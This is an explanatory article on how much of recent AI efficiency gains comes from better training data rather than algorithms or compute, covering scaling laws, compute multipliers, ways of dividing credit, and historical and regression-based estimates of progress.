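# How much recent AI progress comes from better training data

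## What it means to credit progress to data

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. Developers can now build one of a given ability with far less computation than they needed a few years ago. A newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives a best guess that the computation needed falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Researchers usually call this "algorithmic progress". Most published estimates of it include every gain that extra computation does not explain, not only those from cleverer mathematics, and some of these gains come from better training data. Measuring that share requires experiments, and the result also depends on what one counts as data and how one divides the credit.

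### Counting the cost of a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Training sets the values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions of them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Everything afterwards is post-training, in which developers train the model on example answers or use reinforcement learning, where they let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

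Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Chinchilla, a model that Google's DeepMind laboratory described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

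The formula 6ND estimates training compute from the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). By this measure, training a model on a trillion tokens of spam takes as much compute as training it on a trillion tokens of textbooks. Gains from better text therefore end up in the leftover category, the progress that increased compute doesn't explain.

### The scaling law

The standard measure of a pretrained model is its held-out loss, the average prediction error on text that the developers kept out of training. Lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the losses with a formula:

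L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Since compute is 6ND, a fixed budget means choosing between a bigger model and more text. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the constants in the loss formula. With those constants, Gopher's error terms are about 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data. Chinchilla's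 are about 0.08 each, a smaller total, and Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The re-estimate corrected a mistake in one of the original fits. That fit's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the paper's other methods. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to rounding and to a fitting routine that stopped too early, and their corrected fit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) then tried three interpretations of the model sizes, which differ by up to 15%, and the ratio stayed near 20. The best ratio may depend on data quality, however, as Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality text favoured fewer tokens per parameter. Many developers also go far above 20 on purpose (overtraining) to get a small model that is cheap to run.

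### Compute multipliers and effective compute

A compute multiplier is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). If a $100 million training run produces a model that solves 60% of a set of coding tasks, then after a 2× improvement a $50 million run can produce one that does as well. Effective compute is actual compute times the multiplier, so the $50 million run has the same effective compute as a $100 million run using the old method. Amodei says frontier companies often find multipliers of around 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×.

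Some papers call the same quantity a compute-equivalent gain. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues describe how to estimate it from published results by finding a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger one without it, and comparing the training compute of the two.

Under the scaling law with corrected constants, a compute-optimal run could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so rebalancing model size against data was by itself a compute multiplier of about 2× at that scale. If every token in a cleaner dataset were worth two of the old ones, D tokens would enter the formula as 2D. The best loss at any compute budget would then equal the best loss on the old data at twice that budget, so the multiplier would be exactly 2.

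That multiplier is the same for small and large runs, because the improvement scales D by a constant. An improvement that raised the exponent β would give an advantage that widened as runs grew. To allow for this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with C. They found a widening advantage for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Measured progress over time therefore depends on the baseline. If budgets rise and nobody invents anything, efficiency still improves when measured against the older architecture, but not when measured against the transformer.

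### What "better data" can mean

People use the phrase for quite different improvements, and the usual accounts do not treat them alike.

| Improvement | Example | Where it usually lands |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | 1.4 trillion instead of 300 billion | Scale, since D and therefore compute go up |
| Cleaner tokens | Removing duplicates, menus and spam | Algorithmic progress |
| A better mixture | More code and mathematics, less chat | Algorithmic progress |
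| Text closer to the tested tasks | Quiz questions, worked sums | Algorithmic progress |
| Synthetic data | A model rewrites web pages as questions and answers | Algorithmic progress |
| Expert-written data | A doctor's worked answer to a clinical question | Algorithmic progress, or outside the estimate if it covers only pretraining |
| Environments for reinforcement learning | A copy of a shopping site in which a model practises | As for expert-written data |

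So only the quantity of data counts as scale, and sometimes even that doesn't. Moving from Gopher's split of compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's meant training on far more text, but researchers count the gain as algorithmic because total compute barely changed. A larger dataset can also help by reducing how often the model trains on the same pages. If D counts all tokens processed, including repeats, that benefit goes into the leftover category too.

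The rows overlap. A developer who trains a filter to keep whatever text raises test scores is both cleaning the data and moving it closer to the test. Filtering can also discard useful text. The Yandex report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a search for web pages that helped a model answer factual questions. More than 60% of those pages were missing from the final training text, some because nobody had collected them and the rest because Yandex's filters had removed them. The finished corpus combined natural text with rewritten web pages and with problems and solutions generated from scratch, so a single dataset can fall under most of the rows.

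Part of the apparent efficiency gain from synthetic data comes from leaving some compute out of the count. Training and running the model that generates the data takes compute, but Epoch AI points out that the usual count includes only the compute used to train the model that learns from it. The same applies to distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that progress should be split into compute, algorithms and data, and expects data to account for a large fraction of what is now credited to algorithms. Millidge admits to relying on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. But the objection to labeling data gains "algorithmic progress" is fair, and Epoch AI also writes in its newsletter that the term is probably a misnomer.

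*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates pretraining progress by replacing N and D in the scaling law with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, both of which grow exponentially with the calendar year. These terms separate savings in parameters from savings in tokens, whatever their cause, so the growth of effective data is not a measure of how much datasets contributed. An optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) that gets more out of each token would raise effective data even if the text stayed the same, and cleaner text might let a smaller model do the same job, which would count as a gain in effective parameters.

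### Dividing the credit

Suppose better data gives an 8× gain and a better model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) gives 2×, and neither affects the other. Together they make 16×. Eight out of eight plus two looks like four fifths for data, but this is wrong, because efficiency gains multiply. Sixteen is four doublings. Data supplied three of them, so its share is three quarters:

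log 8 / (log 8 + log 2) = 3/4

The four-fifths method also gives different answers depending on how the history is divided. If the 8× had come as three separate doublings, adding the multipliers would give data six parts out of eight. With logarithms, data's share is the same however many steps the history is divided into.

Patel and Han, in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained models on different combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They measured a 12.0× gain from data and a 3.7× gain from recipes, and reported 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. But in logarithms, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as recipes, or 66% of the total.

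Even that share assumes that the gains multiply, and here they did not. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is about 44, but when Patel and Han compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Some of the shortfall may be noise, and some may be real overlap, where a better recipe fixes a weakness that better data would also have fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found similar overlap among changes to the model alone, where improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7× gave 7.9× together.

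When the gains from data and recipe overlap, data's share depends on which change is made first. Patel and Han's figures illustrate this, assuming that both separate multipliers start from the 2019 pair. If the new data comes first, it contributes 12× and the recipe only a further 1.25×, for 15× in total, so data's share is 92%. If the new recipe comes first, it contributes 3.7× and data the remaining 4×, so data's share falls to 52%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over both orders and gives 72%. None of these is the one true share, but the 52% is the relevant figure for a developer who already has the modern recipe.

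The gain from better data also depends on the starting dataset. A good spam filter helps a lot when training on raw web pages, but not at all when the text is already clean.

### Why loss cannot simply rank datasets

Any multiplier requires a measure for matching the old model against the new one. Held-out loss works well for two recipes trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 saved models and found that models with the same training data and the same loss also do about equally well at predicting the right answers to test questions. This held even between transformers and Mamba, a very different architecture. When the training data changed, the relation between held-out loss and loss on the test answers shifted substantially.

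Scoring each model on held-out text from its own dataset fails because some text is easier to predict. The constant E differs between datasets, and a corpus of cookie notices would produce a very low loss. Scoring every model on one common text fails too, because the dataset that most resembles that text tends to win. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 528 models on six datasets and tested them on one another's text. Even when they extrapolated to unlimited parameters and tokens, models could do substantially worse on another dataset's text than models trained on that dataset, including between two similar-looking general-purpose mixtures. A multiplier based on loss on a common text can therefore be infinite, because no amount of training on the old dataset can bring the loss below a certain level that the new dataset can reach.

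It is less clear how much loss misleads in practice. In the Yandex report, loss on held-out training documents agreed with benchmark rankings only 42% of the time, against 87–94% for other validation texts. The 94% is slightly inflated because Yandex chose that code validation set for its agreement with programming benchmarks. Yandex was comparing training settings rather than datasets, so the problem can arise even when the training text stays the same. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs of every size and data strategy fell on a single curve linking loss to test results. Loss may have tracked test results there because the strategies were ways of expanding a dataset rather than rival corpora.

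Researchers who compare datasets have therefore mostly turned to benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) made this switch explicitly, on the grounds that loss-type measures can conflict with task performance. Benchmark scores are noisy, however. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets and repeated the runs with different random starting points. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between otherwise identical runs reached 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at one billion parameters about 80% of the time.

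Small errors in score can become large errors in a multiplier. If ten times more compute adds 5 points to a score, a chance difference of 2 points changes the multiplier by a factor of 2.5. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found single benchmarks too noisy at small scale to rank methods finely, and returned to loss as its main measure. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) selected benchmarks whose scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and were above chance.

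Careful selection reduces the noise, but it also narrows what "better" means. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include medical papers, patents and court opinions, scored well below models trained on an older set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The test consisted of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and Patel and Han suspect that much of the Pile was of little use for it.

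## The historical case that datasets drive machine learning

Researchers argued that data matters more than algorithms long before anyone could estimate a compute multiplier for either. At first they mostly argued about having more data, and the debate turned later to better data, which is what matters for algorithmic progress.

### More text, simpler methods

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to improve a grammar checker. Researchers at the time mostly compared learning methods on collections of a million words or less. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) kept the existing methods and collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. The methods had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains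 the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand.

They trained four methods on growing portions of this text and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the corpus size, up to a billion words. Accuracy for "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million labelled words to 98.8% with a billion. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they reported that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. They urged the field to spend less effort comparing methods on small corpora and more on building large ones.

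The choice of method still mattered at a billion words, and tests on small corpora had been misleading about which to choose. A very simple method that looked only at the neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Two of the methods did make more similar mistakes as the data grew. When one was wrong, the other was right 26% of the time at a million words and 16% at a billion.

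Banko and Brill also sorted a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. More text might have fixed 57% of them. Another 42% depended on context that the method did not use, so more text would not have helped. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested the argument on an even simpler problem, estimating how often each word occurs. They found that many estimates stabilized within a billion words but some did not, and concluded that the statistical modelling needed attention too.

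One experiment in the 2001 study tested the effect of label quality. Banko and Brill started with a million correctly labelled words and had classifiers label more text automatically. When they trained on all the automatic labels from 500 million words, accuracy on "then" and "than" fell to 76%. When they kept only the labels from the same text on which ten classifiers agreed, accuracy was 96%. Adding more filtered labels stopped helping after 100 million words, when accuracy peaked at 97%.

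Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the general case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They pointed to a trillion-word corpus of unfiltered web text, whose word-sequence counts Google had released in 2006. The corpus was full of misspellings and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, a carefully annotated standard collection, and they judged that the size outweighed the errors. In speech recognition and translation, they wrote, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less data. They also described a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that filled gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photos to draw on and quite well with millions.

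"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" was an opinion piece with no new experiments, and its main comparison varies both the complexity of the model and the amount of data. If a simple model with a lot of data beats an elaborate one with little, we still don't know how an elaborate one with a lot would do. Neural language models later settled that in favour of elaborate models. Halevy and colleagues distrusted abstract representations that match no human word, but neural networks, which learn such representations, have displaced word-count models. Their advice to learn from unlabelled text, because there is so much more of it, has held up much better, and pretraining works this way.

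### How long algorithms and datasets waited

Alexander Wissner-Gross looked for evidence in the timing of breakthroughs. His *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay on the website Edge, lists six famous advances and how old the key algorithm and key dataset were at the time of each.

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
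| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet nears human object recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games at human level, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

If the algorithms had existed for eighteen years and the datasets for less than three, a lack of data may have delayed progress in the field.

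The averages depend heavily on the choice of dates. Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from its first publication, even where the winning system used a much later variant, but dated some datasets from their latest version. Watson's sources included Wikipedia, which was ten years old by then, but the essay dates it from an update one year earlier. If algorithms were dated the same way, GoogLeNet's would be about zero years old, because its specific architecture was new in 2014. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games, most of them around thirty years old, and the program produced its own training data by playing them.

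A bigger problem is that the list contains only successes. If a breakthrough needs several ingredients, it tends to come soon after the last of them arrives, so looking back from a breakthrough will usually turn up something recent. A fair test would include datasets that were available for years without leading to a breakthrough. Google's trillion words might qualify, because the company had them eleven years before its researchers proposed the transformer.

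The order of events can also be misleading. People are more willing to pay for a large dataset when a method looks ready to use it, so the breakthrough follows soon after the dataset even if the method was the hard part. Cheaper computing makes the effects of data and methods even harder to separate, because old algorithms become practical to run at about the same time as large datasets become practical to store.

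### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet, the collection of labelled images on which Google trained GoogLeNet, had already set off the boom in neural networks two years earlier. Timothy B. Lee tells the story in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, on the site Understanding AI. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton began the work in 2007 with little thought of neural networks, so in this case the method's apparent readiness was not the reason for building the dataset. The team did need another new technology, Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that labelling the images with student workers would take more than 18 years, and Mechanical Turk cut that to two. Li's team first published the dataset in 2009, and the finished version held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

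The dataset did not bring rapid progress by itself. Li started an annual competition in 2010, using a subset of 1.4 million images. Support vector machines, an established technique that doesn't use neural networks, won the first two years with only small improvements. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet. It had the right label among its top five guesses 85% of the time, 10 percentage points better than the 2011 winner. The competition data had been available since the first year, so the jump came from the method and the computing power behind it.

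But AlexNet's method was old too. It was a convolutional network, a design Yann LeCun had developed about 20 years earlier, and Lee finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's design. The main difference was size, with 60 million parameters in AlexNet and 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. In the 1990s LeCun didn't have the chips or the images to train a network that large. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics processors (GPUs), which ran it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. According to the University of Toronto, he spent about a year adjusting and retraining it.

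Li has described 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together for the first time. If removing any one of the three would have lost the whole gain, the Shapley value would give each a third of the credit, and data would get no extra credit for having arrived late.

### 300 million images

By 2017 the best image networks had over a hundred layers, but researchers still trained them on about a million ImageNet pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a 101-layer network on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. The team then trained the network further on standard tasks and compared it with the same network trained without JFT.

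Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4 in the best version. When the team trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, performance again grew with the logarithm of the amount of data. Bigger networks benefited more. The larger dataset added about 3 points on COCO for a 152-layer network, but 1.87 for a 50-layer one. More detailed labels barely mattered. With 30 million images, using 18,000 categories instead of about 1,000 raised the score only from 31.2 to 31.9.

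These are modest gains for 300 times the data, and the JFT network also used about seven times the compute, training for 36 million steps compared with 5 million for the ImageNet network. The subset experiment has the same flaw, because every network made four passes through its images, so ten times more images also meant ten times more compute. On a COCO validation set, the ImageNet network scored 34.5 after its 5 million steps. The JFT network scored 35.0 after 12 million steps and 36.8 after 36 million, so most of its lead came with the longer training.

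Still, the ImageNet network had already made about 150 passes through its data, and more passes would probably have added little. With more images, the extra computation remained useful. Abhinav Gupta, a member of the team, considered the results an underestimate because the training settings came from experience with a million images and nobody had searched for better ones (Gupta, 2017, *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*).

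All this evidence is about the amount of data, so today's estimates would attribute most of the gain to scale. The experiment is weak evidence of how much improving the data helps at a fixed compute budget.

### The rival claim for computation

The same history can also support the view that computation drives progress, since more data usually means more computation. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each, researchers worked hard to encode what people know about the problem, but their systems were then beaten by search or learning at a larger scale.

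Sutton and Wissner-Gross both use Deep Blue's chess victory to support their arguments. Wissner-Gross identifies a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games as the key dataset behind it. Sutton credits massive search with special hardware and software, and adds that learning did not play a big role. Neither tried to estimate how well Deep Blue would have played without the factor the other emphasizes.

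Sutton argues against hand-built knowledge, not data collection, so the two positions are less opposed than they look. His essay mentions huge training sets only once, as something that speech recognition systems used together with more computation. Go is a harder case for the view that data comes first, because Go programs used computation to produce their own data by playing against themselves. Self-play works when a game's rules decide who won, but no such rules decide whether an essay is good, and the first large language models had to learn from text that people had already written. Sutton and Wissner-Gross both work backwards from successes, which weakens both histories.

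### The claim since 2025

Jack Morris applied the data argument to language models in his essay *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), which matches four breakthroughs with four sources of data. Deep neural networks used ImageNet, and transformers used the text of the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback used people's judgments of which answers were good. Reasoning models learned from verifiers, which are programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Morris argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that researchers would have found another way to learn from the web if nobody had invented the transformer.

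The main evidence for that last point comes from a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer. Researchers spent about a year adjusting its design until it performed about as well as BERT, an early transformer, when trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that each dataset limits how much any model can learn from it. But two designs can perform equally well without either having reached a limit, and equal performance doesn't show how much compute each design needs in general. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage widens with scale, which suggests that doing without it would have required much more compute.

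The four sources are also not all entirely new. Programmers have had compilers since the 1950s. By 2024, language models had become able to write programs worth checking, which took better models as well as a source of feedback.

Beren Millidge's August 2025 essay is more relevant to algorithmic progress than most of what came before because it is about better data. Millidge thinks few purely algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact in recent years. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and both depend heavily on their datasets. Millidge considers smaller advances, such as the Muon optimizer, far less important than improvements in data. From 2022 to 2024, developers mostly made models and datasets larger and improved the data, while the core architectures and training methods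 hardly changed.

The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Millidge considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs much better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. Much of that material resembles the benchmarks, which partly explains Qwen3's higher scores.

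This comparison is useful because it holds the architecture roughly constant, but it doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Millidge acknowledges that Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so some of the improvement comes from more data. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on equal numbers of tokens from each dataset.

Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which seemed to come from large AI developers. This is good evidence that developers value the data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them. However, Millidge compares paying experts to write out their reasoning to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers encoded specialists' knowledge by hand. Sutton would expect that sort of effort to help at first and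 then plateau.

In 2025, Millidge thought that the contribution of algorithms might be growing again as new architectures and optimizers came into use. The essay lacks measurements of where the gains come from. To get them, Millidge proposes training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes on each year's data, at fixed compute, and expects most of the gains to come from the datasets.

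## Regression estimates from hundreds of past models

Several teams have estimated the pace of progress from published results, without training any models of their own. They record each model's release date, the resources that went into it and its test score, then fit a formula that predicts the score from the resources and the date. If a 2020 model scores higher than a 2015 model that used the same resources, only the formula's date term can account for the difference, and researchers interpret that difference as algorithmic progress.

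### Compute, algorithms and images

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to about a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Leaving out random noise, their formula is:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(images)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Accuracy is therefore the product of two fractions, one for compute and one for data, and a shortage of either limits it. Erdil and Besiroglu measured compute and images relative to AlexNet, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The year terms allow the same compute or the same number of images to produce higher accuracy in later years.

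The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, so a year of progress had about the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8. With uncertainty in the fit taken into account, the estimated doubling time for effective compute was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The estimated growth in effective data was 38% a year, but the interval was −47% to +134%, so effective data may not have grown at all.

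The method depends on models trained with more or less compute than was typical for their year. If every lab had used the typical amount, date and compute would have risen together and no formula could have separated their effects. In an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a member of the team wrote that more models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help substantially.

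### The Shapley decomposition

The coefficients don't directly show how much of the improvement came from each source, because the effect of extra compute depends on how good the algorithms and data already are. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, this time with three contributors instead of two.

With the published coefficients, predicted accuracy rises from 60.7% for AlexNet to 86.8% for a hypothetical 2020 classifier with 1,000 times the compute and 100 times the images, a gain of 26.1 percentage points. To divide this gain among compute, images and date, we start from AlexNet and change them one at a time, which can be done in six orders.

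| Order of changes | Gain from compute | Gain from images | Gain from date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, images, date | 14.3 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Compute, date, images | 14.3 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Images, compute, date | 14.8 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Images, date, compute | 5.9 | 2.3 | 18.0 |
| Date, compute, images | 5.7 | 2.8 | 17.7 |
| Date, images, compute | 5.9 | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| Average | 10.1 | 2.6 | 13.4 |

Compute raises accuracy by more than 14 points if it is added before the date and by less than 6 if it is added after, when accuracy is already high. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. By this measure, compute accounts for 39% of the gain, images for 10% and algorithms, represented by the date, for 51%.

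The split varies a lot between real pairs of models. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 42% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later network, to algorithms, 44% to compute and 15% to data. For the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, which trained on the same number of images, they attributed 65% to algorithms and none to data. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, rounds the overall split to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

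That 10% covers only the number of images. The formula treats the 300 million images in Google's JFT collection, with about a fifth of the labels wrong, the same as 300 million perfectly labelled ones. If correcting the labels raised accuracy, the gain would count as algorithmic progress. This matters less for networks such as AlexNet and ResNet50, which trained on the same ImageNet pictures, but language models have no such common training set.

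### Two hundred language models

Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers, covering 2012 to 2023, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models were scored on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the third called Penn Treebank. To stop a few papers from dominating the results, they used at most three models per paper in their main analysis.

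Their version of the scaling law uses effective parameters and effective data, which depend on the year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here α′ and β′ are annual growth rates. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula, testing each on models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 6.1 months. Pooling the estimates from different versions gave 7.5 months. Their headline estimate is about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 3× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 64×.

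If the pooled rate held from 2014 to 2023, it would compound to a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and every gain in their table is below 10,000×. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. On a log scale, compute therefore accounted for about 58% of the growth in effective compute, and algorithmic progress for the other 42%.

### Where better text goes

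The formula has a variable for the number of tokens but none for their quality. Suppose that the typical token becomes more useful each year because datasets improve, and that algorithms also get more out of each token. Call these two multipliers q and a. The data term is then really

B / (q × a × D)^β

If q grows at a rate g_q and a at a rate g_a, the fitted rate is their sum:

β′ = g_q + g_a

A rate of 0.9 could come entirely from better text, entirely from better algorithms, or half from each. All three cases predict the same loss for every model in the table, so adding more models of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

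To estimate the effect of data quality separately, the regression would need a measure of it for each model. Ho and colleagues knew which models were transformers, so they could add a term for the transformer's effect. They found a gain of 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), which is about 23% of all algorithmic progress when measured in logarithms. They had no similar record of how well each developer had filtered its text, and they list the inability to separate data quality from efficient use of data among the study's limitations.

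Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 on different datasets of the same size. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources cut the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text from 8.27 to 5.59. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that a year of algorithmic progress reduced perplexity by about 10%. At that rate, changing the dataset was worth nearly four years of progress.

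Much of that gain presumably came from training on the same kind of text as the test. Ho and colleagues expected this effect to distort only a few scores, such as GPT-2's, from before developers routinely included Wikipedia. For recent models, underestimating the benefit of better data may be a more serious problem. A large collection of worked mathematics problems could greatly improve a model's reasoning without much improving its predictions of Wikipedia articles, and the estimate would leave out most of that improvement.

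The time trend also includes changes other than better data and training methods. Splitting words into smaller pieces can reduce measured perplexity by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged model. Newer models also read more of the preceding text before making each prediction. By the paper's rough calculation, the resulting drop in loss may be 10–60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

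### Parameter efficiency or data efficiency?

The formula has separate trends for parameters and data, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how much data contributed. In the earlier version of the paper, the central estimates imply that effective data grew about 2.5-fold a year and effective parameters only 6%, but neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero.

A decrease in either error term could explain why loss fell over time. Developers also tended to enlarge models and datasets together, so few models in the table help distinguish between the two explanations. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of their table. When the estimated trend for parameters was higher, the one for data was lower. The sum of the two trends was positive in about 95% of the resamples, so the evidence for overall progress was much stronger than the evidence for either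 part.

Small changes to the method can produce strange results. In one variant, which counted training data differently, the central estimates imply that effective parameters shrank by 40% a year while effective data grew 23-fold. Across that family of variants, the doubling time for effective compute still stayed between about 3 and 9 months.

Most of the estimated progress came from data efficiency, as one would expect if datasets had improved a lot. But Anson Ho, the first author, later wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter that he considers this weak evidence, because the intervals are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

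### From text prediction to benchmarks

Later studies replaced loss on old text collections with benchmark scores, which cover more of what people use models for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so the team estimated a difficulty for each benchmark and a single capability number for each model. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it.

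They then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × log F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b covers everything else that makes a model better. To estimate k, the team used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four members. Models within a family had the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should mainly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

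Although the paper describes b as algorithmic quality, b also includes dataset quality. The estimate of 6× is also fragile because it relies on k from only 12 models. With k from the Llama 2 family, the rate is 4× a year, but with k from Llama 3.1 it is 20×. The less extra compute seems to help, the larger the share of the improvement that falls to b. Across the families, the uncertainty ranges from 1× to 50×.

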